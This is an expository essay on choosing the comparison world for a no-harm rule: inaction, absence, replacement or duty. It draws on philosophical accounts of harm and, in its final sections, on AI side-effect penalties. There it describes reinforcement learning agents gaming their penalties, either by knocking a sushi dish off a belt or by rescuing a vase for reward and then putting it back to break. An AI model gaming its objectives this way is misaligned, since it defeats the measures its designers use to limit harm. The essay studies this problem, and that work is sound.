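# Choosing the comparison world for a no-harm rule: inaction, absence or a replacement actor

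## What a no-harm rule compares, with one case worked three ways

A no-harm rule forbids an agent from leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Such rules are old and widespread. Doctors repeat "first, do no harm". John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. Courts order people to pay for harm they have done. Eggleston (2025) points out in *Some Acts Really Harm* that such purposes require a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

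Whether an action left someone worse off depends on what we compare their actual condition with. Philosophers call this comparison world the baseline. Two people can agree on what an agent did and what resulted, but disagree about whether she did harm because they use different baselines. If the drafter of a no-harm rule doesn't name the baseline, someone else has to settle that disagreement, usually after an accident.

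### The counterfactual comparative account

Most philosophers who write about harm compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) gives the standard version of this account: an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Carlson argues against the account but grants that it is simple, probably the most widely held view of harm, and able to explain things its rivals struggle with. One of these is how death harms a person. She has no condition after death to compare with her condition before it, but the life she had can be compared with the life she would have had.

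From here on, "harm" means overall harm unless otherwise stated. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life harms you in one respect but benefits you overall.

As a formula, for one person:

harm = well-being in the baseline − actual well-being, or 0 if that difference is negative.

If a person is at 50 and would have been at 70, she has suffered a harm of 20. If she is at 80 instead, the harm is 0, and her gain of 10 is not counted. Because harm cannot go below zero, a benefit to one person cannot cancel a harm to another in the total.

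The phrase "had the agent not performed the act" does not settle the formula's first term, because it removes the act without saying what happens instead. Eggleston sets out three readings of the phrase that Alastair Norcross, a critic of the account, distinguishes: the agent is inactive, the agent is absent, or things go as they do in the closest possible world, meaning the world without the act that is otherwise most like the actual one. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account in closest-world terms, as many philosophers do. This reading has an awkward result in cases of preemption, where a bad act forestalls a worse one. A violent man who chokes somebody has done no harm, on this reading, if his next most likely act was even more violent.

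Carlson has a less dramatic example that should worry a drafter more. You may throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000. A thin ring around it wins $1,200, but you are not good enough to hit the ring on purpose. Hitting board 2 wins $100, and a complete miss wins nothing. Suppose you hit board 1, and the dart would otherwise have landed in the ring. On the account Carlson is testing, hitting board 1 harmed you by $200. Suppose instead that you hit board 2, and would otherwise have missed everything. Then hitting board 2 benefited you by $100. Yet nobody has any reason to aim for the $100. The account measures each throw against a different baseline, so the two verdicts cannot be compared. Carlson concludes that the account cannot capture why harm matters to someone deciding what to do. The narrower and more useful lesson for a rule-writer is that every available option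 should be compared with the same world.

Norcross thinks that in ordinary talk about harm, context already determines which alternative an act is compared with. In an example that Eggleston discusses, a father writes a will that leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited all of it, but given his conduct as a son he deserved none. The father counts as having harmed him in a conversation about the son's investment plans, but as having done him a kindness in one about the son's behaviour. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully call an act a harming one day and truthfully deny it the next, even though no fact about the act had changed. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), accepts that the comparisons are sensitive to context and uses this to answer objections. Whoever is right about the English word,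 a rule that many people will apply on different days cannot depend on what they happen to be talking about.

A deeper worry is that often no fact settles what would have happened. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh of LSE argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) similarly concludes that if physical processes are chancy, the standard treatment of counterfactuals makes the value of an event for a person indeterminate. A drafter cannot eliminate this indeterminacy, but she can reduce it by describing the alternative more precisely. For example, "had she sat idle at the controls from eight o'clock" allows far fewer possible outcomes than "had she not done it".

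### Comparing with how the person was before

One could try to avoid counterfactuals by comparing the person with her own earlier condition. This is appealing because a medical record or a bank statement shows what that condition was, so nobody has to imagine it.

Most writers reject this baseline because of cases like the one Immerman calls Slow Decline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. A patient has a disease that makes him feel steadily worse, and his doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Suppose his well-being was 60 before the treatment and is 50 after it, and would have fallen to 30 without it. The doctor has harmed him by 10 if we compare his condition now with his condition before the treatment, but if we compare it with what would have happened otherwise, she has done him no harm and has spared him a loss of 20.

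Immerman argues that a before-and-after comparison fails here because it combines the effects of the disease and the treatment, which were both at work between the two measurements. Medical researchers test a drug by comparing patients who received it with patients who did not. A baseline should hold constant whatever the act did not bring about. The before-and-after test also fails in the opposite direction, by missing harm. If a doctor gives a patient who is about to recover a drug that delays his recovery, he is no worse off than he was the day before, so the measured harm is 0 even though the drug has deprived him of weeks of health.

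One fix is to count only the worsening that the agent caused. In Immerman's counterexample, you push a pedestrian out of the path of a car and she skins her knee. You caused the injury and left her worse off than she was a moment earlier, but on balance you did her no harm, because the car would otherwise have hit her.

The earlier-condition baseline still has defenders. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) replies that the patient in Slow Decline does suffer harm, but that it does not follow that the doctor harms him. She concedes that someone born with a painful condition has never been better off, so she adds a second test that counts being badly off as a harm in itself. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) applies the earlier-condition test to events, but holds that an event harms a person only if it causes them to become worse off than before.

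Neither reply helps much in writing a rule. Unruh's view is about when a person is in a harmed state, whereas a no-harm rule governs conduct, and she expressly leaves the question of who harmed whom to a separate theory. Zhou does address what events do to people, but his account covers harm in some respect, which the skinned knee plainly is. To judge the push as a whole, someone has to weigh the knee against the collision that never took place, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what would have happened without the push.

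Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same choice. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will fail to identify harmful actions in some scenarios. For their own definition, they use causal models, which represent how outcomes depend on actions and so can be used to calculate what would have happened under a different action.

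### Petersen on the harm principle

Aarhus University's *Guestspeaker* notice lists a talk by Thomas Søbirk Petersen, a philosopher at Roskilde University, titled "Being worse off - but in comparison with what?" Petersen examines the harm principle, which descends from Mill's dictum and holds that the state has reason to criminalise conduct in order to prevent harm. His later *Harm and Criminalization* (Petersen, 2020) considers three families of baseline. The first is the person's earlier condition. The second, which he calls baselines from mankind, is how people normally fare. It works badly for well-off victims, since a rich man may still be doing better than most people after a thief has taken his car. The third, which Petersen prefers, is counterfactual. On this view, one person harms another if the act makes the victim's well-being lower than it is in the closest world where the first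 person did not do it.

Petersen admits that the test has uncomfortable results. If I break one of your fingers, and in the closest alternative somebody else breaks all ten, I have not harmed you. The test also counts some innocent conduct as harmful. Someone who gives 5% of her salary to charity harms the recipients if her nearest alternative was to give 6%, though not if it was 4%, and no legislature wants to criminalise her giving. Defenders of the harm principle therefore narrow it, usually to harms that are also wrongful, but Petersen thinks this defeats their own argument. Once they use a moral theory to identify the wrongful harms, that theory is enough to determine what to criminalise, and the harm principle is unnecessary.

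This is a serious objection to a foundation for criminal law, but it has less force against a hospital board or a water company, which mostly wants a test that staff can apply without first agreeing on a moral theory. Petersen also considers a reckless driver who breaks the leg of a man heading to the airport, causing him to miss a flight that crashes. On the counterfactual baseline, the driver made him better off. Petersen responds that the law should look at types of act, because reckless driving usually harms people or puts them at risk even if this instance did not. A drafter at such a body can likewise forbid a kind of conduct because of its usual results, while still using the baseline to measure what a particular act did.

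### Three baselines and one water plant

The closest possible world is a poor comparison for a rule because it depends on guesses about what this agent, with this character, would have done next. Three more definite options are a world where the agent does nothing, one where the agent is absent, and one where another actor takes its place.

The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent is present but does nothing to the person during the period in question. In the absence baseline, the agent never existed, was never present, or never entered service. In the replacement baseline, whoever would have acted in the agent's place does so. In a fourth, the duty baseline, the agent does exactly what she was obliged to do. Often the choice makes no difference. If a stranger trips you in the street, you would have stayed upright had he stood still, stayed at home, or been replaced by another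 pedestrian. The baselines give different results when the agent holds a post, when other people have made plans that depend on her, or when someone else is waiting to step in.

Suppose a town that once drew clean water from an old supply built a treatment plant, created the post of operator, and abandoned the old supply. One night the operator gets the chemical dose wrong, and 10 people fall ill. If she had done nothing on her shift, the water would have gone out untreated and 40 people would have fallen ill. If nobody had ever filled the post, the town would have kept its old supply and nobody would have fallen ill. If her deputy had been on shift, he would have made a smaller mistake and 4 people would have fallen ill.

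Since illness is a loss of well-being, the formula becomes the number of people who are actually ill minus the number who would be ill in the baseline, or 0 if the result is negative.

| Baseline | Ill in the baseline | Ill in fact | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Absence | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Replacement | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Replacement, with a worse deputy | 15 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the only change is that the deputy is less competent and would have left 15 people ill. The operator has turned the same valves and the same 10 people are in hospital, but the harm against replacement has fallen from 6 to 0 because the deputy, who was at home at the time, would have done worse.

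Each of the three figures correctly answers a different question. A manager deciding whether to keep the operator on the night shift or give it to the deputy needs the replacement figure. A council asking whether it should have built the plant needs the absence figure. An engineer who wants to know whether the operator's work made the water safer that night needs the inaction figure. A rule that uses the word "harm" without specifying the comparison causes problems when each of them reads it to suit the job at hand.

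Totals can understate harm, because harm is a relation between an act and a particular person and, as Immerman notes, one act can harm one person and help another. The table assumes that the groups overlap as much as possible: the operator's 10 are all among the 40, the careful deputy's 4 are all among the 10, and the 10 are all among the careless deputy's 15. If the operator and the careful deputy would instead have dosed different parts of the network, and the deputy's 4 were all other people, then all 10 of the operator's victims would be worse off than they would have been with the deputy. The harm against replacement would be 10, not 6. A rule that protects individuals therefore has to apply the formula to each person before adding up the results. Otherwise, the 4 people the operator spared will offset 4 of the people she made ill.

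### The choices a rule-writer has to make

The drafter has five decisions to make, and making them in order helps because each one determines what the next is about. She first chooses the comparison world, which could be inaction, absence, replacement or perhaps duty. In the water plant case, that choice alone changes the calculated harm from 0 to 10.

Then she has to say when the comparison world departs from the actual one. Suppose the plant had an automatic doser, which the operator switched off at midnight before dosing badly by hand at one in the morning. If she does nothing from one onward, 40 people fall ill in the comparison world, but if she does nothing from midnight onward, the doser keeps running and perhaps nobody falls ill.

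Once she has chosen the comparison world and the moment, she must decide whether other people react to the change or carry on exactly as they did. The absence figure of 10 holds only if the town responds to the empty post by keeping its old supply. Then she must decide how to handle uncertainty. The example gives exact numbers for worlds that never existed, which no real investigator will have. The deputy might have left 4 people ill on a good night and 15 on a bad one, and the rule needs a method for turning that range into a verdict.

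Last, someone must have the authority to make these choices and apply them in a disputed case. The operator will favour the inaction baseline, under which she harmed nobody, and the people in hospital will favour the absence baseline. If her employer is liable for harm measured against the replacement baseline, and also hires the deputies, it can cut its liability for that night from 6 to 0 by employing a worse deputy.

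## Comparing with the agent doing nothing

Immerman has recently defended the inaction baseline in detail, calling the view the "worse than nothing" account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if it leaves that person worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Jonathan Bennett, Shelly Kagan and others had discussed similar views, but few people were defending one when Immerman took it up.

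He derives the account from three conditions that any baseline for harm must meet. One, which he draws from Slow Decline, is that the comparison world must hold outside factors constant. The disease being treated is an outside factor because the treatment did not cause it and the patient would have had it anyway. If the treatment causes a second illness, that illness is not an outside factor, and the comparison world must leave out both the treatment and the second illness. Otherwise a doctor would never be responsible for side effects.

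The baseline must also replace the act with something neutral. Otherwise, inflicting an injury seems harmless when the comparison is a larger injury, and giving a gift seems harmful when the comparison is a larger gift. Immerman thinks that acting neutrally towards someone means, at a minimum, neither helping nor harming them. He concedes that this is circular, since it uses the idea of harm to test theories of harm, but he thinks such circularity is acceptable in a test, though not in a definition. It is a bigger problem in a rule, because staff need a neutral alternative that they can recognise without first deciding what harm is. Immerman's candidate is doing nothing to the person.

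His remaining condition is that the baseline must keep harm separate from obligation. People are sometimes obliged to harm someone, and sometimes break an obligation without harming anyone. Drafters are most likely to resist this condition, because it rules out the duty baseline.

### Knight, kind words and golf clubs

The violent man of the previous section is the basketball coach Bobby Knight, in a fictional story by Norcross that Hanna condensed. Knight takes offence at something a philosopher called Phil has done, and chokes him. He has been going to anger-management classes, and if he had not used what he learned there, he would have dismembered Phil instead. On the closest-world reading, the choking did Phil no harm. Eggleston points out that the more malevolent a person is, the more often this reading will count his attacks as benefits. The reading errs the other way with kind people,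 more often counting their help as harm.

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines Knight pleading that the alternative was dismemberment. Phil could agree and still point out that he would have been much better off had Knight left him in peace. The worse than nothing account defines harm by that comparison.

Immerman's Kind Words case has the opposite structure. A friend cheers up a sad woman with kind words. If he had not said them, he would have offered to take her out for a meal, which would have made her happier still, so on the closest-world reading the kind words harmed her. The philosopher Ben Bradley's golf-clubs case is about withholding a benefit. Batman buys a set of golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman had not decided to keep them, Robin would have received them and been better off, so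 on the closest-world reading Batman's decision harmed Robin. To many people, Batman seems merely to have failed to benefit him.

With some made-up levels of well-being, the formula from the previous section gives these results:

| Case | Actual level | Level in the closest world without the act | Level if the agent does nothing | Harm, closest world | Harm, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight chokes Phil | 40 | 5 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
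| Kind words | 60 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Batman keeps the clubs | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The inaction baseline matches the ordinary verdict in every row. Some defenders of the counterfactual comparative account reply that Batman did not act when he kept the clubs, so there is no act to assess. Immerman responds with a version in which the Joker persuades Batman to give him the clubs. Batman clearly acts in this version, but Robin still seems unharmed, and the inaction baseline still gives 0.

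The case is harder if Batman gives Robin the clubs and then takes them back. Immerman admits that intuitions conflict here. Together, the two acts leave Robin where he would have been if Batman had done nothing, but the taking alone deprives him of something that was briefly his. Immerman thinks his account can accommodate both reactions, depending on whether we assess everything Batman did or only his last act. This flexibility helps explain why people are torn, but anyone judging a complaint from Robin would have to choose which to assess.

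Other philosophers have tried to fix the closest-world reading without turning to inaction. Hanna proposes comparing the act with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of the same type, where the agent's basic intention determines the type. Knight intended to hurt Phil. Without that intention he would presumably have left Phil alone, so the choking counts as a harm. But suppose Knight also has the delusion that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character, and would have beaten Phil to improve him if he had not been trying to hurt him. Then the choking again does not count as a harm. On Fred Feldman's approach, Knight's attacking Phil was harmful, because Phil would otherwise have been left in peace, but his choking Phil was not. Immerman finds it hard to accept that the choking was not harmful, since in Norcross's original version it partly crushes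 the victim's windpipe. Both proposals still depend on what Knight would have done instead, whereas the inaction baseline does not.

### What "doing nothing" has to specify

Comparing an act with the agent doing nothing leaves several things open, including when the agent is supposed to do nothing. Immerman means the time during which the agent performed the act. If a boy knocks over his sister's Lego tower, the comparison world is one where he does nothing to her in those few moments, whatever he did earlier in the afternoon.

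Trivial effects are another difficulty. Anyone who breathes in a shared room uses up a little of the oxygen, so taken literally, everyone in the room is always doing something to the others. Immerman suggests that "doing nothing" could mean either doing virtually nothing or neither harming nor benefiting, but does not choose between them. The choice is easier for a drafter, because the second definition uses the word "harm" in the test for harm. The first needs a threshold, but a committee can set one.

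In the baseline world, the agent may also be doing something to someone else. In one of Immerman's examples, a person bops her neighbour on the shoulder. If she had not done that, she would have pulled his hair. If she had done nothing to him, she would have pestered whoever was sitting on her other side. The neighbour's baseline is the world where she pesters the other person, because there she does nothing to him.

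A rule should define doing nothing *to* a person by the effects on that person, not by the agent's aims. Suppose a factory owner pumps so much water from a river that a farm downstream dries out, without ever thinking about the farmer. If the rule looks at effects, the comparison world is one where the pumps are off, or at least running slowly enough to spare the farm. If doing something to a person means aiming an act at him, the owner has done nothing to the farmer, the pumping carries over into the comparison world, and the harm is 0. Immerman's examples count against this second reading. Breathing counts as affecting the other people in the room, and someone who steps on a stranger's foot by accident has harmed him.

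### When doing nothing is itself terrible

With the inaction baseline, a no-harm rule forbids only leaving people worse off than they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Norcross gives an extreme example, which Eggleston discusses at length. A woman stumbles on a cruel experiment, and the scientist running it hands her a control panel with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing within thirty seconds, a man will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, each lower number reduces it slightly more, and button 0 spares him entirely. She presses 99, so he suffers only slightly less than if she had done nothing.

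On the inaction baseline she has benefited him. Norcross thinks this is plainly wrong, because she could have spared him all suffering by pressing 0. Eggleston accepts that she benefited him and defends this verdict with two variations. In the first, pressing nothing gives the man extreme pleasure, button 99 gives slightly less, and button 0 gives none. If the woman presses 99, he still gets almost all the pleasure available, but it is natural to say she harmed him, because she took away a little of what he was about to enjoy. The second variation restores the agony and adds 11 buttons, numbered 100 to 110. Button 100 is as bad as pressing nothing, and the rest are worse. Pressing 99 now looks more clearly like an improvement, although its effect is the same as in the original case. Calling it a harm with 100 buttons and a benefit with 111 would make the verdict depend on buttons that nobody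 pressed.

Eggleston adds that only a monster would choose 99, and that to call the act a benefit is not to praise her for it. That seems right about the word "benefit", but it also means that she has fully complied with a no-harm rule that uses the inaction baseline, even though she could have spared him everything by pressing a different button.

Neglect is an everyday example of this problem. Immerman imagines a man called Bob who adopts a dog and then neglects it. An owner who lets his dog starve does wrong by doing nothing. But he also does nothing in the comparison world, so the two worlds are the same and the harm is 0, however much the dog suffers. The closest-world reading can also give the wrong answer. If the owner is so cruel that he would otherwise have beaten the dog, then starving it counts as a benefit.

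Anyone whose job is to look after someone else can use the same loophole. If the operator of the water plant had slept through her shift, 40 people would have fallen ill. The formula would give a harm of 0, because 40 people would also have fallen ill if she had done nothing.

### The duty baseline

One repair is the duty baseline, which compares what the agent did with what she was obliged to do, a standard Immerman calls the moral minimum. Knight would have met this minimum by nodding calmly at Phil, ignoring him or wishing him a pleasant day. Choking Phil falls below it, and donating a kidney to him goes beyond it.

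The repair closes the loophole because an owner who met his obligations would have fed the dog. Starving it is therefore a harm, whatever cruelty he might otherwise have turned to. At the water plant, suppose that even the correct dose would have left 2 people ill, and that both are among those who actually fall ill. The operator who doses badly then does a harm of 10 − 2 = 8, and the operator who sleeps through the shift does a harm of 40 − 2 = 38.

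Negligence law makes a similar comparison. A court asks whether the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and if so, whether the injury would have happened even with reasonable care. A careless doctor whose patient would have died even with the best treatment has generally not caused the death, legally. Because the comparison is with careful conduct, a court can hold a lifeguard liable for doing nothing.

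But negligence law is about who must pay, and the duty baseline works less well as a measure of who got hurt. Immerman's main counterexample is a case called Dog Attack. A parent is walking with a toddler when an angry dog runs out of a house and is about to attack the child. The only way to stop the dog is to throw a rock, so the parent throws one, which injures the dog's shoulder and drives it away. If the parent was obliged to do this, then what the parent did is also the moral minimum, so the dog is no worse off than in the baseline and the harm is 0. Yet the parent clearly harmed the dog. On the inaction baseline, the harm is the shoulder injury, and whether the parent was right to inflict it is a separate question.

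Immerman supports this with an observation about how people defend themselves. A police officer accused of harming a man denies the harm if he replies that he didn't do anything to him, but offers an excuse for it if he replies that he was only doing what he was supposed to do. A duty baseline would treat every good excuse as a denial of harm. This is a problem for institutions that record injuries, because a hospital using that baseline would record no harm from any procedure its doctors were obliged to perform, however badly the patient fared.

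A kindness can also count as a harm under the duty baseline if it is smaller than the one owed. Immerman's example is a man who promises his spouse to do something nice for his in-laws and falls a little short. If the in-laws start at 50 and he brings them to 57, when the promised treat would have brought them to 60, the duty baseline gives a harm of 3. It would be odd for them to complain that he had harmed them, though his spouse may have grounds for complaint.

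Defining harm as leaving someone worse off than duty requires is circular if one of the duties is not to harm, as it is in many moral theories. Immerman does not think this is necessarily fatal, because not every use for an account of harm requires one that is free of morality. The circularity is a bigger problem in a rule, because "Leave nobody worse off than they would have been if you had followed this rule" gives the operator no instruction. The duty has to come from somewhere else, such as a dosing manual or a feeding schedule, and the rule is then only as good as that document. If the manual sets the dose too low, an operator who follows it harms nobody by the rule's definition.

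Klocksiem brings duty in at a different point. As Carlson, Johansson and Risberg describe his view in *Doing Harm* (2023), the counterfactual comparative account determines only whether someone has suffered a harm. Whether a particular agent *did* the harm depends on whether the agent was causally or morally responsible for it, and an agent can be morally responsible by failing in an obligation to prevent it. On this view, Batman did no harm by keeping the golf clubs, because he had no obligation to give them to Robin, but the dog's owner did harm because he was obliged to feed the dog.

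Carlson and colleagues think Klocksiem's attempt to clear Batman fails. If Batman's decision is a harm to Robin, they argue, then Batman has harmed Robin, just as someone who performs a kick has kicked. They also argue that Klocksiem can clear Batman only by counting non-occurrences, such as Robin's not reaching a certain level of happiness, as harms in their own right. But then a man who receives $50 is harmed by not receiving $1,000. Klocksiem's view also gives the wrong answer if Batman owns two new sets of clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one when he would otherwise have given him the better. Batman is the active cause of Robin's having the worse set, so the view implies that he does harm by giving a generous present.

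The argument from kicks is a minor problem for a drafter, because a rule can stipulate that only people who had a duty to prevent a loss are responsible for failing to prevent it. The other two objections arise because Klocksiem's account still relies on the closest-world comparison. A drafter could keep his idea that failing to help counts as harm only where there was a duty to help, and use the inaction baseline for everything the agent actively does.

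Immerman's own answer to neglect leads to much the same arrangement. He holds that neglect can be gravely wrong without being a harm. If you are looking after your niece at the beach and ignore her while she drowns, you have done something extremely bad, but drowning her yourself would have been worse. He thinks this difference is lost if neglect and attack are both simply harms. He does not claim that every harm is worse than every failure to help. A man who walks past a drowning child because he does not care has acted far worse than a woman who accidentally steps on someone's foot. Immerman thinks neglect is so bad partly because it usually involves a great deal of suffering and partly because the neglectful person has typically taken on an obligation and failed to meet it.

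This answer is persuasive about the morality of neglect, but a no-harm rule based on it would not protect the dog. If harm excludes neglect, the rule needs a second clause requiring specific people to provide specific kinds of care. Keeping the clauses separate has practical advantages over merging them in a duty baseline, because the record can show that the parent was right to injure the dog and that Bob was wrong to neglect his, even though he did nothing to it.

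### A kick and a song

People often do more than one thing to someone at once, and Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this is fatal to Immerman's account. In their main case, Hard Kick, Nice Song, Alexander kicks Brian very hard, which causes him very intense pain. At the same time he sings Brian a nice song, which gives him fairly intense pleasure. If Alexander had not sung, he would still have kicked. In the mirror case, Softer Kick, Nicer Song, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard while singing her a much better song, and without the kick she would still have sung. Again with made-up numbers:

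| What the agent does | Brian's level | Brianna's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Kicks only | 20 | 40 |
| Sings only | 60 | 80 |
| Kicks and sings (actual) | 30 | 70 |

On Immerman's account, an act harms a person if they would have been better off had the agent done nothing to them. Brian would have been at 50 instead of 30, so the account implies that the singing harmed him by 20, although it was the one thing that made his evening more bearable. Brianna would have been at 50 instead of 70, so the account implies that the kick did not harm her and, if we define benefit in the same way, that it benefited her. The closest-world reading gets both cases right. Without the song Brian would have been at 20, so the song did not harm him, and without the kick Brianna would have been at 80, so the kick harmed her by 10.

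Johansson and Risberg had already criticised the account in *Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023). In one case there, Batman asks Catwoman, a golf expert, which clubs to buy for Robin's birthday. She recommends an excellent set and he buys it. If she had not recommended that set, she would have suggested a cheaper one. If she had ignored the question, Batman would unknowingly have bought an even better set. On the inaction baseline, her good advice therefore harmed Robin. Johansson and Risberg now concede that this verdict is defensible, because Batman's plan to buy a present was already under way without Catwoman and she interrupted it. They make a similar concession about Dark Knights, where a second attacker is waiting for the victim. This defence does not work for the kick and the song, because everything that happens to Brian comes from Alexander.

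The quickest way to avoid the problem is to deny that Alexander performs two acts and say that he performs only one, singing-while-kicking, which was harmful. Johansson and Risberg reply that this requires a very unusual view of what an act is. It also rules out the obvious truth that Alexander did one thing that harmed Brian and another that did not.

Johansson and Risberg next consider assessing people instead of acts. On this view, an agent harms a person if that person is worse off than they would have been had the agent done nothing to them. This revision correctly implies that Alexander harmed Brian, but it also implies that Alexandra did not harm Brianna, even though Alexandra kicked her. They hold that for one person to harm another is just for the first to do something that harms the second. Otherwise it would make sense to tell someone that she had harmed you even though nothing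 she did had harmed you.

A more careful revision compares the actual world with one where the agent neither performs the act nor does anything else instead. If Alexander doesn't sing and does nothing in place of singing, he may well still kick Brian, and the song then correctly counts as harmless. But the story doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Alexander wants to show off that he can do two things at once and has no interest in kicking alone. If he didn't sing, he would talk to Brian while kicking him. In the comparison world, he neither sings nor does anything in place of singing, so he doesn't kick Brian either. Brian is at 50 in that world, so the song again counts as a harm.

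The last revision Johansson and Risberg test looks at each act in isolation. An act harms someone if they would have been worse off had the agent done only that act than if the agent had done nothing to them. This gives the right verdict in both cases. The song alone yields 60, against 50 for doing nothing, so it is not harmful, while the softer kick alone yields 40, so it is. Johansson and Risberg already find it strange that the harmfulness of a real act should depend on a comparison between two worlds that never existed. They then describe Two Chemicals, in which Alexandria injects Brianne with two substances at once. Together the substances cause enormous pleasure, but either one alone would cause enormous pain, so the test implies that both injections harmed Brianne.

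Johansson and Risberg point out that the ordinary counterfactual comparative account gets all three of these cases right, so none of them is a reason to prefer Immerman's account. They grant that his account does better in the Knight case. Simultaneous acts can also cause trouble for the ordinary account. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme describes Al Capone shooting the gangster George Moran with a revolver while stepping on a TNT detonator. Moran dies from both. If Capone had not shot him, the explosion would have killed him anyway, so on the closest-world reading the shooting did Moran no harm. The inaction baseline avoids this result, because Moran would have lived if Capone had done nothing.

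Thieme sorts the possible outcomes into those worth wanting for the person, given what was available, and those not worth wanting. An act is harmful if it belongs to the group of acts that would give the person an outcome not worth wanting. Shooting Moran belongs to the group "shoot him or blow him up", so it harms him. This is hard to apply as a rule because two ward managers could disagree about which outcomes are worth wanting. Thieme considers a patient who picks a drug that leaves her with a life barely worth living when another drug would have cured her. He is inclined to say that the drug benefited her, but he grants that it would not be unreasonable to disagree.

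The disagreement about the kick and the song is partly about whether to hold the agent's other conduct fixed. We judge the song harmless because we assume that the kick would have happened anyway. In *Actualism and Joint Harm*, Thieme (2025) argues that the leading accounts of harm go wrong because they hold fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. Immerman appears not to have answered this objection in print.

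### Judging an agent's total effect

A no-harm rule can apply to everything the agent did to a person during a period, rather than to each act separately. The agent then breaks the rule if those acts together left the person worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Alexander has broken this rule, since Brian's total is 50 − 30 = 20, but Alexandra has not, since Brianna is at 70 instead of 50.

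Johansson and Risberg also consider this version and offer no counterexample to it. They agree that Alexandra's total effect on Brianna is not harmful, but object that this claim is much less interesting than the one Immerman set out to defend. Philosophers want to know what makes an event harmful, and Johansson and Risberg think the harmfulness of a total must depend on the harmfulness of the events that make it up. That may be so, but we can calculate the total without dividing it up. An investigator at the water plant does not need to assign a share to each valve the operator turned in order to compare the 10 people who fell ill with the 40 who would have. The objection therefore does not defeat a rule about total effects. Immerman had already moved partly in this direction. For killings with more than one killer, he suggested asking whether the whole set of acts was harmful, but he left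 open how to divide the harm among them.

Such a rule lets Alexandra kick Brianna whenever she likes, provided that she sings well enough to make up for it. A company could contaminate a family's well and stay within the rule by paying for the children's schooling. This may be acceptable if the rule is meant to decide whether an agent's presence has left someone worse off overall. If people have a claim against particular acts, the rule must also prohibit those acts by name, which it can do without a baseline. The rule also needs a date from which to start the total, because if last year's songs count, Alexandra can save them up to offset later kicks.

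## From what moment the do-nothing comparison runs

Most agents governed by a no-harm rule act many times, so a drafter who chooses the inaction baseline must also say when the inaction begins. The water-plant operator switched off the automatic doser at midnight and dosed badly by hand at one. The harm is 10 if the inaction begins at midnight and the doser would have kept everyone well, but 0 if it begins at one, when the doser was already off.

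Between 2018 and 2021, artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, so the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it. Such damage is called a side effect. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so the researchers tried a general penalty for changing the world, which raised the question of what to compare the changed world with.

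### Three starting points

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total at each step:

total = task reward − β × d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world at step t, and s′ₜ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three choices of s′ₜ.

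| Baseline | Symbol | The world it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Initial-inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world at step t if the agent had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise-inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world at step t if the agent had acted as it did until step t − 1 and then done nothing |

The number in brackets is the step at which the agent starts doing nothing. "Doing nothing" means taking a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

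The starting-state baseline is the before-and-after comparison that most writers on harm reject. When an agent is trying to score well on it, the baseline can also encourage interference, in which the agent prevents a change that it would not have caused. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for every departure from that state can do better by knocking the dish off the belt.

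Both inaction baselines avoid this, because the customer also eats the sushi in a world where the agent does nothing.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

To show how the initial-inaction baseline can go wrong, Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns the agent a reward of 50. Each episode lasts 20 steps.

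To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step at which the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 3. Instead, the agent lifts the vase off the belt at step 1 and collects 50 points. It can then leave the vase where it is or put it back on the belt at step 2. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 4.

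If the agent leaves the vase alone, the vase is intact from step 3 to step 20, whereas in the initial-inaction baseline it is broken. The worlds differ for 18 steps, so the agent finishes with 50 − 18 = 32. If the agent puts the vase back, the worlds differ only at step 3, and the agent finishes with 49. The agent therefore scores best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back to be destroyed. Undoing its own effects to return the world to the baseline in this way is called offsetting.

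With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses no points for rescuing the vase, because the vase was intact at the start. It loses 17 points for putting the vase back, one for each step from 4 to 20.

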